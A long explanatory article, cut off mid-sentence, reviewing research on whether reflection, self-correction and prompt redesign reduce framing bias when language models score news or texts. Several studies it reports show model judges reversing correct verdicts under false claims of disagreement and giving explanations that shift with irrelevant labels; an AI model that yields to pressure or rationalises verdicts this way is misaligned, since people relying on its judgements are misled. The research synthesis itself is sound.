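More thinking didn't reliably reduce the biases in any model. It also didn't reliably reduce any of the six biases, including framing, although five items per bias would be too few to detect a modest change. An instruction to repeat every number in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five anchoring items, but only by an average of 1.5% of the scale.

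The amount of thinking in the experiment varied less than the limits set for it. With thinking on, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 437 to 620 tokens on average, however high the limit. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit and kept thinking even when the limit was zero. So the experiment doesn't show what effect much longer reasoning would have.

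Other results on framing are more favourable to reasoning. Kraishan cites a study by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models but did no better on other biases. Ge and colleagues also found that reasoning models resisted framing when choosing between gambles. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice still shifted with the wording, and GPT-5 still contradicts itself on some reversed questions. Reasoning seems to help most when the model can reduce both wordings of a question to the same calculation.

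Comparisons with and without reasoning also depend on whether the model actually refrains from reasoning in the "without" condition. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning. When they told 29 open models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time.

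This can greatly change the result. For the most accurate of the 36 models Ariel and colleagues tested, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with asking for a direct answer, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing one. They measured accuracy rather than bias, but the same problem could hide a benefit or a harm in a framing test. Their remedy, forcing a direct answer, is also becoming harder to apply fairly because the leading companies' flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off.

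## Why can a second look leave the bias in place or spoil a good score?

A second look can leave a framing effect in place because the model's input still contains the same framed text, no new facts about the event, and usually its own first score. It can also make scores worse, because a model that changes wrong scores will change some right ones too. Studies of intrinsic self-correction have measured both problems, although mostly on questions with known answers rather than on scores for news.

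A little algebra shows why rereading may achieve nothing. Suppose alarming wording raises the first score by $f$ points and would raise a fresh second reading by $f'$ points. If the reviewed score gives weight $w$ to the first score and $1-w$ to the second reading, the framing gap after the review is

$$G_{\text{after}} = wf + (1-w)f'$$

When the wording affects both readings equally, $f'$ equals $f$ and the gap stays the same for any value of $w$. Reflection can help only by making $f'$ smaller, and a visible first score then reduces the benefit. With invented numbers, if reflection cuts the effect of the wording from 0.8 points to 0.2 but the model gives its first score three quarters of the weight, the gap falls only to 0.65 points.

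Some review prompts deliberately include an earlier verdict. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the judge receives its prior verdict and an analysis of its possible biases, then makes a final decision. If the judge wrote the analysis, it adds no information about the case. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) has people and models rate a film review from 1 to 10 after seeing another annotator's rating and explanation.

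### Repairs and spoiled answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023; a different Huang from the author of the yes-no study) is the best-known warning about self-correction. In its experiments, models answered a question, criticised their answer and then answered again. On grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so a request to reconsider may push the model towards one of them.

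These models are long out of date, but the study also explains why earlier work had found gains from revision. Some researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense test.

Other gains came from review prompts that contained instructions missing from the first prompt. In a constrained writing task, reviewing raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and the review lowered it to 75.1. The gold-news study may have the same problem, because it introduced the long-term trend at the review stage. The researchers could have tested this by asking for a long-term view in the scoring prompt and checking whether the review still helped.

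Whether a review raises accuracy depends partly on how accurate the first answers are. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of errors that the review repairs, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

$$\text{new accuracy} = a + (1-a)r - ah$$

and the review helps only if

$$r > \frac{ah}{1-a}$$

Suppose 900 out of 1,000 first answers are right and the review spoils 5% of them, or 45. The review then has to correct more than 45% of the 100 wrong answers to improve the total. If only 500 first answers were right, spoiling 5% would lose 25, and the review would have to correct just over 5% of the 500 wrong answers to improve the total.

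Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these rates in 29 open models on reading comprehension, grade-school math and causal inference. The table shows four of the results.

| Model and task | Right at first | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, math | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
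| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

Llama-3.1-70B matches the example above almost exactly. It needed to correct about 46% of its errors to offset the right answers it changed to wrong ones, but it corrected only 35%. Olmo corrected a smaller share of its errors but still improved overall, because it rarely changed a right answer.

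Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on math after reviewing its answers, even though 19.1% of its initially correct answers became wrong. It started with few correct answers, so the review spoiled only 44 while repairing 381. At the same rates of repair and spoiling, a review would lower accuracy on any task where the model starts above about 65%, and a model that starts at 90% would lose nearly 14 points. The gain may also overstate how much reasoning the model repaired. Zhang counts an answer as wrong if the software can't read it, so fixing an answer's format can count as a repair.

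Accuracy fell after review in 20 of the 28 models that did the reading task, compared with 10 of 28 on math and 9 of 26 on causal inference. The reading task is the closest of the three to text scoring, because the model reads a text and judges it. Zhang also tried five review instructions on the same first answers from 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy on the reading task, with a neutral instruction lowering it the least. Forceful instructions to switch answers made more correct answers wrong than they corrected.

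Stronger models have fewer errors to fix, and those errors may be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model. DeepSeek's fixes would add only one percentage point to its accuracy, and changing just over 1% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain.

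The same study suggests that many repairs don't come from noticing a mistake. The Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, so it must have fixed many answers by solving the problem again. When the prompt included the error location the model had given, its repair rate fell to 12.8%. A model that rescores an alarming headline by starting over reads the same wording again, so the framing may bias the second score too.

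Some reviews change nothing because the model never carries them out. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested Reflexion, a method in which a model reflects and tries again only if it judges its answer wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged itself right on every question in two benchmarks, so it never reflected. When the researchers forced it to reflect, its score fell below the baseline. A tester who finds the same framing gap before and after a review should therefore check how many individual scores changed.

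### Tasks that let the model check its answer

Self-correction works much better when the model can check its answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic puzzles, hard reasoning problems, expert exam questions and word games. In the logic puzzles, called SAT problems, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that the whole formula is true. A solution is easy to check, even though it can be hard to find.

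On these puzzles, the review removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%. No model spoiled correct answers on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. A model that tried again without checking would probably have spoiled more. The review significantly improved the pooled results of the five models on every benchmark, so the 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule.

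The averages hide large differences between tasks. On multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5's review changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Since only 35% of its first answers were right, it lost about 38% of its right answers and corrected about 20% of its wrong ones. On the logic puzzles, it lost none of its right answers.

Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy each type of reasoning problem was to check and how much reasoning it needed. Review helped more on problems that were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65) and on those that needed more reasoning (0.54). On problems that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, review tended to leave performance unchanged or make it worse. The models' ratings are rough, but judging the severity of an event looks more like recommending a film than solving a logic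 puzzle.

Asking a model to review its answer can make the answer worse when there is no single right one. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to review its clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced it in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. It seems to have treated the request for a review as a request for a different clue. The other four models improved at least slightly, so the problem may be specific to this model. It would still be serious in a scoring system, because the model would change most scores whether or not they were biased.

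### Why a framing gap has no answer key

The repair-and-spoil formula requires a known right answer, which a severity score doesn't have. If a model gives a flood a 4 under an alarming headline and a 3 under a neutral one, either score could be right, or the right score could be 3.5. Changing the 4 to a 3 on a second look might therefore repair the score or spoil it.

Matched pairs are a partial substitute. If two headlines state the same facts, they should get the same score, so a tester can count a pair as right when its scores match. In the formula, $a$ becomes the share of pairs that match before the review, $r$ the share of mismatched pairs that match after it, and $h$ the share of matching pairs that no longer match after it. Suppose 70 out of 100 pairs match at first. If 30% of the other 30 pairs start matching after the review and 10% of the 70 stop matching, the review gains 9 matching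 pairs and loses 7, leaving 72.

Matching scores can both be wrong, so a test also needs events that really differ in severity. When headlines stress different facts, the model's score after reading the full article can serve as a reference, although the headline may have influenced that score too.

A model can check its answer to a logic puzzle by substituting it into the formula, but to check a score for framing, it would need the score it would have given the other wording. A tester can compare the two scores, but an ordinary review gives the model only one version. If the model is told to correct for bias, it has to estimate whether the wording affected its score, in which direction and by how much. A wrong estimate leaves some of the gap between the scores in place or over-corrects it.

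The missing answer key also makes it hard to choose which scores to review. On the reading task, reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%. Zhang then trained a separate program to predict from the first answer whether a review would help, and accuracy rose to 86.0% when the model revised only the answers the program selected. That program was trained on questions with known answers, so a similar one for severity scores would need other evidence of which scores are wrong.

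### The pull of an earlier score

In an anchoring study of 192,000 calls to eight judges, Kapetanovic and colleagues showed how an earlier score can affect a new one. They compared a prompt with no history, a prompt that only called the text a revision, and a prompt with the full note, including a random prior score. The full note lowered GPT-4.1's scores by an average of 0.411 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

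With 4 as the pass mark, the note lowered GPT-4.1's pass rate by 14 percentage points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 22. Its effect on scores was much smaller for code reviews (0.05 points on average over the eight models) than for summaries, creative writing and factual answers (about 0.3 points).

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of these errors when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.26% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. When the prompt called the case a revision without showing the label, it corrected 22.97%, so the revision wording alone did no harm. Showing a model an earlier wrong verdict during a review could similarly prevent about half of the corrections it would otherwise make.

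The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly. When GPT-4.1 saw false labels for these messages, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the false label on 17 of the 167 messages that it labelled correctly without one.

Even when GPT-4.1 could not see the classifier's labels, replacing them all with its own would have lowered accuracy slightly, from 49.7% to 48.8%. It corrected 48 of the classifier's 222 errors but mislabelled 52 of the 219 messages the classifier had got right. With step-by-step analysis, it would have corrected 82 errors and spoiled 70 right labels, raising accuracy by less than three percentage points while changing many more labels.

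The researchers tested two possible remedies, step-by-step analysis and a warning to disregard earlier scores and other history. The table shows the effect of the history note under each prompt.

| Prompt | Effect on numerical score | Effect on accuracy of labels | Right labels changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.429 | −7.8 points | 10.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.633 | −5.5 points | 13.4% |
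| Warning | −0.457 | 0.0 points | 4.3% |

On the single summary used for the numerical test, step-by-step reasoning made the effect clearly larger, while the warning left it about the same. On the message labels, the warning improved the effect on accuracy by 7.8 points compared with the standard prompt (95% interval 1.8 to 13.7). The result for step-by-step reasoning on the labels is too uncertain to tell whether it helped or hurt.

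The model received all of these prior scores and labels as metadata, or background information about the case. Applying the results to a score that the model has just given is an inference, and it may not hold. A prior score below the pass mark suggests that someone rejected an earlier version of the text. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 moved from mostly 5s to 4s whenever there was a prior score, and a prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. The suggestion of an earlier failure may have mattered more than the number, and a model's own first score doesn't suggest an earlier failure.

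Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then got a second chance to answer, with its first answer either visible or hidden. It also received advice that agreed with its first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. Averaged over the kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't.

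When the model was shown its first answer and given no advice, it never changed that answer. This is close to a plain second look, which repeats the question and shows the earlier answer but adds no new information. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence without justification. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep a visible answer.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours an answer because the answer is its own. Two tests showed that it was not just copying the answer it saw. In the first, which asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong one, and the model switched away from it 74.5% of the time. In the second, they said that the answer came from another model. Seeing the answer then no longer made the model more likely to keep it. The model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3%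 when it was hidden.

This complicates the comparison with the anchoring study, where scores from elsewhere did have an effect. The latitude experiment asked for facts, while the anchoring study asked for judgements of quality and included a note that may have hinted at an earlier failure. If the latitude result carries over to scoring, a model would change its own severity score less readily than someone else's, and an ordinary review would leave much of the framing gap in place. This would need to be tested on matched headlines, because the latitude experiment didn't ask the models to reflect or look for bias.

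*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they can correct when the same errors come from outside, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the model's mistake often prompted a correction, so the models were able to correct these errors but did not do it unprompted. A framed score is probably harder to correct because it contains no definite mistake to find.

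### Explanations that fit the verdict

A model can also generate a plausible explanation for a biased score. If it first wrote that an event is severe because the headline contains the word "heartbreak", that explanation stays in the context during the review, and the model may treat it as evidence.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied how irrelevant labels affect the explanations models give for their verdicts. Five small open models compared summaries labelled as the work of a language model or an older program. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. When the labels were false but the models' verdicts stayed the same, their explanations still changed extensively. With two of the models, the new explanations often leaned towards the label.

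When the researchers then revealed the true labels, the judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts, even though the summaries were the same. Assessing accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made almost no difference: the judges still changed 76 to 82%. The rate fell to 5 to 22% when they had to collect quotations as evidence first and then score only from those notes.

This experiment is weaker evidence about anchoring than it appears from the numbers. In the standard version, the false labels had barely changed the verdicts, so the later changes may be a response to being told of a correction. Collecting evidence first also led the judges to call most pairs a tie, which may have left them less reason to change their verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. But the explanations did change with irrelevant labels, so a new explanation after a review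 is poor evidence that the model has reassessed the text. The gold-news example had a similar problem, since the model called its score too optimistic and then raised it.

Admitting to a bias is not evidence of good judgement either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal one. DeepSeek V4 got 23% of its matches right, where guessing would give 33%, and its average confidence was 88%. After Lee revealed the right answers, the model with the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations.

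Each model learned the right answers before it explained itself, an advantage that a model reviewing a headline doesn't have. Three texts are too few to show how common the problem is, and the explanations came after the matches they described, so they couldn't have improved them. Even so, being able to describe a bias fluently may not make a model any better at avoiding it.

### When a review sounds like disagreement

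Models that stick to their own answers can also give them up too easily when someone objects. In the latitude experiment, when the model's first answer was hidden from it, opposing advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes's rule would justify, while supporting advice had close to the right effect. A review prompt that implies a mistake could therefore lead a model to change a first score that was fine.

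*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested this in nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged whether texts were unsafe, toxic, written by AI or evasive about politics. The researchers then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns, using mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority or a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed.

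The false claim was the most effective scripted challenge. After ten turns, it had changed 25 to 71% of yes/no verdicts, depending on the task. When another model wrote challenges to suit the conversation, about half of all verdicts changed. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt changed only 2 to 9% of verdicts, so ordinary noise explains little of the changes above.

Mild doubt is the closest of these challenges to an ordinary review. One expression of it changed 14% of yes/no verdicts but only 0.5% of ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, which suggests that severity ratings could be hard to move by asking again. However, the study counted a rating as changed only if it moved by at least two points, or from the middle of the scale to one end. It would have missed most changes the size of the framing effect in the Chinese study, where emotional headlines raised severity ratings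 by about 0.75 points on average.

With the scripted challenges, 56 to 63% of the changes moved away from the correct label on the tasks that had one. This doesn't necessarily mean that the challenges steered judges towards wrong answers. For yes/no verdicts, the share of changes that make things worse is

$$\frac{ah}{ah + (1-a)r}$$

If right and wrong verdicts are equally likely to change, $h$ equals $r$ and this share is $a$, the initial accuracy. If a judge was right 60% of the time and changed its verdicts at random, 60% of its changes would turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Accuracy still falls, but this could be because the judge changes verdicts indiscriminately rather than because it is especially susceptible to bad arguments.

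The researchers also chose borderline texts, which are harder to judge than usual. Scripted challenges changed a smaller share of verdicts, by 5 to 13 percentage points, in a sample of ordinary texts from one safety dataset. Borderline cases still matter for framing, because the wording of a question has the most influence on them.

A judge's consistency on repeated questions did not reliably predict how it would respond to challenges. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent of the nine judges, changing 2% of its verdicts under repetition and trivial changes, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. When challenged, judges tended to become stricter in yes/no verdicts and more lenient in ratings, so a review could shift all the scores in a system even if it left the framing gap unchanged.

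### Repeated reviews can settle on a biased score

The strongest evidence for repeated review comes from moral self-correction, in which a model is told, for example, to avoid stereotypes. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (a different Liu from the first author of the gold-news study), repeated the instruction in each round. Performance improved on all six of their tasks and then levelled off. On questions about social bias, the model reached its best result in the first round and kept it. Making its text less toxic took about six rounds on average.

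This is good evidence that a general instruction can improve answers without outside feedback, and that the answers need not swing back and forth. Most of the analysis covers one 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-7B. Liu and colleagues suggest that the instructions activate moral concepts inside the model and make it less uncertain, so its answers vary less from round to round.

However, a model can also settle on a bad answer. When the researchers gave Zephyr immoral instructions in every round, its internal activations became more toxic than with no instruction and stabilized at that level. A single immoral instruction partway through had an immediate effect, even after several rounds of moral ones. Where the model settles therefore depends on whether the instructions are moral or immoral.

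For toxic text, the right direction is obvious, because less toxicity is better. A severity score could be too high or too low, and the instruction to remove bias doesn't say which. Repeated reviews may then settle on different scores for different wordings. Suppose each review moves the score a fixed share of the way towards a final value $s^*$:

$$s_{t+1} = s^* + k(s_t - s^*), \qquad 0 < k < 1$$

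Here $s_t$ is the score after $t$ reviews, and a smaller $k$ means the score settles faster. If the final value is 3.6 for an alarming headline and 3.0 for a neutral one, the framing gap approaches 0.6 points rather than zero as the model completes more reviews.

More rounds of review can also make models worse at recognising a good answer. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models reason in separate steps, find the faulty step and start again from there. This method repaired more answers than it spoiled, further evidence that intrinsic self-correction can work on problems with definite answers. But over successive rounds, the models became better at flagging wrong answers and worse at recognising the right ones still under review. A model reconsidering its headline scores could similarly change one that was already fair.

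## What reduces framing effects more reliably than reflection?

Changing what a model reads, or how the user asks the question, reduces framing effects more reliably than asking the model to think again. A source label can't influence a score if the model never sees it, and a consistent lean towards "yes" cancels out if the user also asks the opposite question. Loaded wording in the text itself is harder to counter. For news scores, the best-supported remedy is to supply the article with the headline, which removed 54 to 80% of the severity shift in the Chinese study.

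| Remedy | What it can remove | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the article | Guesses based on the headline | A longer prompt | The article may have the same slant |
| Hide the source and earlier scores | The pull of those cues | Almost none | A source can be real evidence |
| Restate the text neutrally | Loaded wording | One call | The restatement may add its own slant |
| Ask the question both ways | A steady lean towards yes or no | One call | Frames in the text remain |
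| Show the opposite frame | Part of the gap between wordings | Three calls | Tests cover social bias, not news |
| Combine judges | Errors that the judges don't share | One call or person per judge | Shared biases remain |
| Steer the model's internal state | Part of the gap between wordings | Access to the model's internals | Accuracy can fall |

### Removing the source and earlier scores

Hiding the source takes almost no effort, and a user can easily measure how much the source affects the score. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich news item about Germani and Spitale's source-label study, suggests scoring each text twice, once with the source and once without. If a statement gets 85 points without a source and 60 with one, the label has lowered the score by 25 points.

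That difference isn't always a bias, since a model may need to know the source to judge truthfulness, though it usually doesn't to judge tone or the quality of an argument. Deleting the label also fails if the text itself reveals the source. Dehkordi and colleagues found that the models they tested could often identify a company from anonymised news.

The software should also leave out earlier scores and pass on only the text. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a note with a random prior score lowered most judges' scores. A warning to ignore the old score did not reliably help. They also point out that judges often decide whether a draft needs another revision, so old scores can easily be passed along with the text.

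### Rewriting the text before scoring it

Tversky and Kahneman's remedy was to convert every version of a problem into one standard form before judging it. This is simple with percentages. Software can turn both "90% survived" and "10% died" into "90% survived and 10% died", and the framing gap disappears because the model reads the same text in both cases.

Neutral restatement works best on a full article, because it can remove loaded words but can't restore facts that a headline leaves out. "Flood ravages 212 homes" can become "Flood damages 212 homes", but no rewrite can recover the exact number from "Heartbreak as flood wrecks hundreds of homes".

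In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues proposed self-help, in which the model rewrites a biased prompt before answering it. *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) criticises self-help for rewriting prompts without first diagnosing the bias. In its own method, the model decides whether a prompt contains a bias, identifies which kind, and then rewrites the prompt, repeating these steps if necessary. According to that paper, earlier methods do well when a prompt contains one bias but struggle with several at once. This could matter for scoring news, because a single item can easily contain an emotive verb, a source label and a shocking number.

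Having the model rewrite the text in neutral language before scoring it has two advantages over asking it to review its score afterward. The model has not yet given a score that it might stick to, and a person can check the rewritten text. But the model still has to detect the slant, and it may introduce a new one.

A later study that Echterhoff co-wrote suggests that this risk is real. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. For reviews, the summary's label differed from the original's in 14.5 to 16% of cases for three models and 34.5% for Phi-3-mini.

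Those totals include summaries that moved towards neutral, which is what a neutral restatement should do. Readers can use the published breakdown to separate these from summaries that gained a slant, meaning they went from neutral to positive or negative, or from one extreme to the other.

| Model | Reviews: any change | Reviews: new slant | Interviews: any change | Interviews: new slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
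| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 4.7% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 5.0% | 22.1% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 5.0% | 21.9% | 10.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 6.4% | 26.2% | 10.7% |

Phi-3-mini looks much less unusual given that most of its changes turned positive reviews into neutral summaries. The interview summaries are more worrying because about one in ten gained a slant, usually by making a neutral interview sound negative. If a scoring system rated those summaries instead of the originals, the rewriting step would have created a framing effect.

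Some of the changes may come from the labelling. In Alessa and colleagues' example, a customer lists a tablet's good and bad points and then returns it, disappointed. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but both say that the customer is returning the tablet, so the neutral label may be the mistake. The four models are also small or old, and their basic instruction was to summarise rather than to write neutrally.

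Telling the model to avoid framing bias made little difference. With a prompt that included "Do not incorporate framing bias", Llama 3 8B's rate of change went from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews. Making negative words less likely in the output reduced the rate on reviews only to 13.6%, and the summaries then relied more on the beginning of the text.

A stricter method would be to have the model fill in a form with fixed fields, such as deaths, injuries and homes damaged, with "not stated" as an option, which leaves less room for tone. To test any rewriting step, a user can run both versions of a matched pair through it and check whether the results report the same facts in similar language.

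### Asking the question both ways

When the frame is in the question, the user can ask about a property and its opposite in separate calls and combine the answers. If $P$ is the claim that a comment is toxic, the combined estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p(\text{yes to } P) + 1 - p(\text{yes to not-}P)}{2}$$

Each probability can come from the share of yes answers over repeated calls, or from the model's output probabilities if the provider reports them.

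Suppose a model with no lean would call a comment toxic 60% of the time, but this model has a tendency to say yes that adds 10 percentage points to any question. (That is roughly the size of acquiescence in human surveys, according to a 1999 estimate by Krosnick that Braun cites.) The model says yes to "Is this toxic?" 70% of the time and yes to "Is this non-toxic?" 50% of the time, which is 40% plus the same 10 points. The combined estimate is

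$$\frac{0.70 + (1 - 0.50)}{2} = 0.60$$

The lean cancels out without the user needing to know its size or direction. This is useful because the direction varies between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no, including current reasoning models.

Now suppose the comment arrives with a user's complaint calling it "vicious", which makes the model 15 points more likely to consider it toxic. The answers become 85% yes to "toxic" and 35% yes to "non-toxic", and the combined estimate is 0.75. That estimate still includes the full 15-point shift, because the complaint pushes the two answers in opposite directions, just as a more toxic comment would. Asking both ways therefore doesn't remove the effect of a loaded complaint or headline.

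Averaging also can't fix a question that suggests a wrong answer. In *FramingQA*, Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to models reasoning from a false presupposition in the question. "Is this a consumer question?" and "Is this not a consumer question?" both show the model the same wrong label. If seeing the label makes the model believe it, the effect remains after averaging, as it does with the complaint. It's better to list all the possible labels and ask which one fits.

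The cancellation also depends on the lean being equal for both questions. If it adds $a_1$ to one and $a_2$ to the other, then

$$\hat{p} = q + \frac{a_1 - a_2}{2}$$

where $q$ is the answer without any lean. With leans of 10 and 30 points, the estimate in the example would be 0.50 instead of 0.60. Probabilities also can't go above 1 or below 0, so the leans are unlikely to match when the model is nearly certain.

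The opposite question is sometimes harder for the model. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, asked 18 models to judge whether news headlines were genuine. Models were most accurate when the prompt asked how likely a headline was to be "true". Accuracy fell slightly with "real" and "genuine", and considerably with "fake", "false" and "altered". Averaging a good measurement with a worse one can reduce accuracy more than the lean it is meant to cancel, so a user should first test both questions on items with known answers.

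Contradictory answers are useful even without the average. If a judge gives single verdicts instead of probabilities, the formula can only produce 0, 0.5 or 1, and every 0.5 marks an item on which the judge contradicted itself. A moderation team could send those posts to a person. An alternative that takes less compute, which *Benchmarking LLM Competence* credits to Zhao and colleagues, is to estimate a model's lean from an input with no content. This applies the same correction to every text, so it will miss leans that vary from item to item.

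### Showing the model the opposite frame

An ordinary review gives the model one wording, while *DeFrame*, by Lim, Kim and Whang, also gives it the opposite wording. They released the method in February 2026, and the paper appeared in July in the Findings volume of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

One of their examples describes a party after which only Barbara and Richard have stayed behind. Asked who was "acting calm and reasonably", a small Qwen model chose Richard. Asked who was acting irrationally, it correctly said that this couldn't be determined. The full method takes four calls:

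1. The model answers the original question.
2. It writes the opposite question by replacing the evaluative phrase and leaving everything else alone.
3. It reads both questions and writes a one-paragraph guideline for answering them consistently. The guideline must say that traits such as gender can't affect the answer, and that the model should answer "cannot determine" or "unknown" if the evidence is insufficient.
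4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

This gives the model a second wording and a rule that covers both, which a request to reconsider does not. But the model never answers the opposite question, so it still can't compare the two answers for conflicts.

Their measure, framing disparity, is the difference between a model's bias scores under two wordings or, with more than two wordings, the largest difference between any pair. The main tests used eight small models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

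On the stereotype questions, the method reduced framing disparity by 92% on average and overall bias by 93%. For questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B's gap went from −41.4 to 2.7 on a scale where scores run from −100 to 100, and Mistral 7B's went from −27.3 to −1.3.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The right answer to every stereotype question in the test was "unknown", and the guideline prompt recommends that answer when evidence is lacking. A model that always said "unknown" would show no bias and no framing gap. The original benchmark also has versions in which the passage reveals the answer, but Lim and colleagues left them out, so we don't know whether the method makes models say "unknown" when they should give an answer.

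Two other tests don't have this problem, and they showed smaller gains. One used 520 prompts based on stereotypes, such as "Why are males always so logical?", and counted harmful replies. The gap between positive and negative prompts fell from 2.8 to 1.1 percentage points, averaged over the eight models. Part of that fall is automatic, because the gap tends to shrink when there are fewer harmful replies overall. Llama 3.1 8B originally gave harmful replies to 6.3% of positive prompts and 3.2% of negative ones. After the full method, the published averages imply rates of about 2.6% and 0.9%, so the rate for positive prompts went from about twice the rate for negative ones to nearly three times.

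In the remaining test, the models made yes/no decisions about people, such as whether a patient should get a kidney transplant. Lim and colleagues' comparison of women with men shows that the gap grew in three of the eight models, although they describe the improvement as consistent. The average gap fell from 0.17 to 0.07 on a log-odds scale, mostly because of a large improvement in Qwen2.5 7B. Without that model, it fell only from 0.08 to 0.07.

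*DeFrame* also shows how much each stage contributes. The table lists Llama 3.1 8B's framing gaps, starting with revision alone, whose mixed results suggested that reflection is unreliable by itself.

| Stages used | Disability | Gender | Race | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision only | +2.1 | −5.1 | −1.0 | 2.4 |
| Guideline and revision | +3.4 | −2.8 | +0.8 | 1.9 |
| Opposite question, guideline and revision | +0.2 | −2.5 | −0.8 | 1.7 |

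The opposite question clearly helped with disability, but elsewhere it added little to the guideline's effect. The evidence for this question, which gives the method its name, is therefore weaker than the evidence for the method as a whole.

The earlier prompting methods in the comparison used one to three calls per question and did worse overall than DeFrame, which used four. On the harmful-reply test, they generally made models less harmful but often left the gap between wordings in place. The extra calls give DeFrame an advantage, so a fairer comparison would let the other methods use four calls too, for example by answering several times and taking the majority answer.

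Applying the method to news would require a different kind of rewriting. Replacing "ravages" with "spares" in "Flood ravages 212 homes" makes the headline false, whereas a question in which "calm" is replaced with "irrational" is still a question. To write a true headline with the opposite slant, the model would have to mention the homes that stayed dry, and it can only do that if it has the article.

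If the rewriter is reliable, a simpler option is to score both wordings and average the scores. If the alarming version gets a 4 and the reassuring one a 3, the result is 3.5 whichever version was the original, apart from random variation. The average can still be wrong, because the alarming wording may distort the model's judgement more than the reassuring wording does.

### Combining several judges

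Averaging the scores of several models is a natural way to cancel out their mistakes, but it only works on mistakes that differ. If $k$ judges have framing gaps $G_1$ to $G_k$, the gap in their average score is

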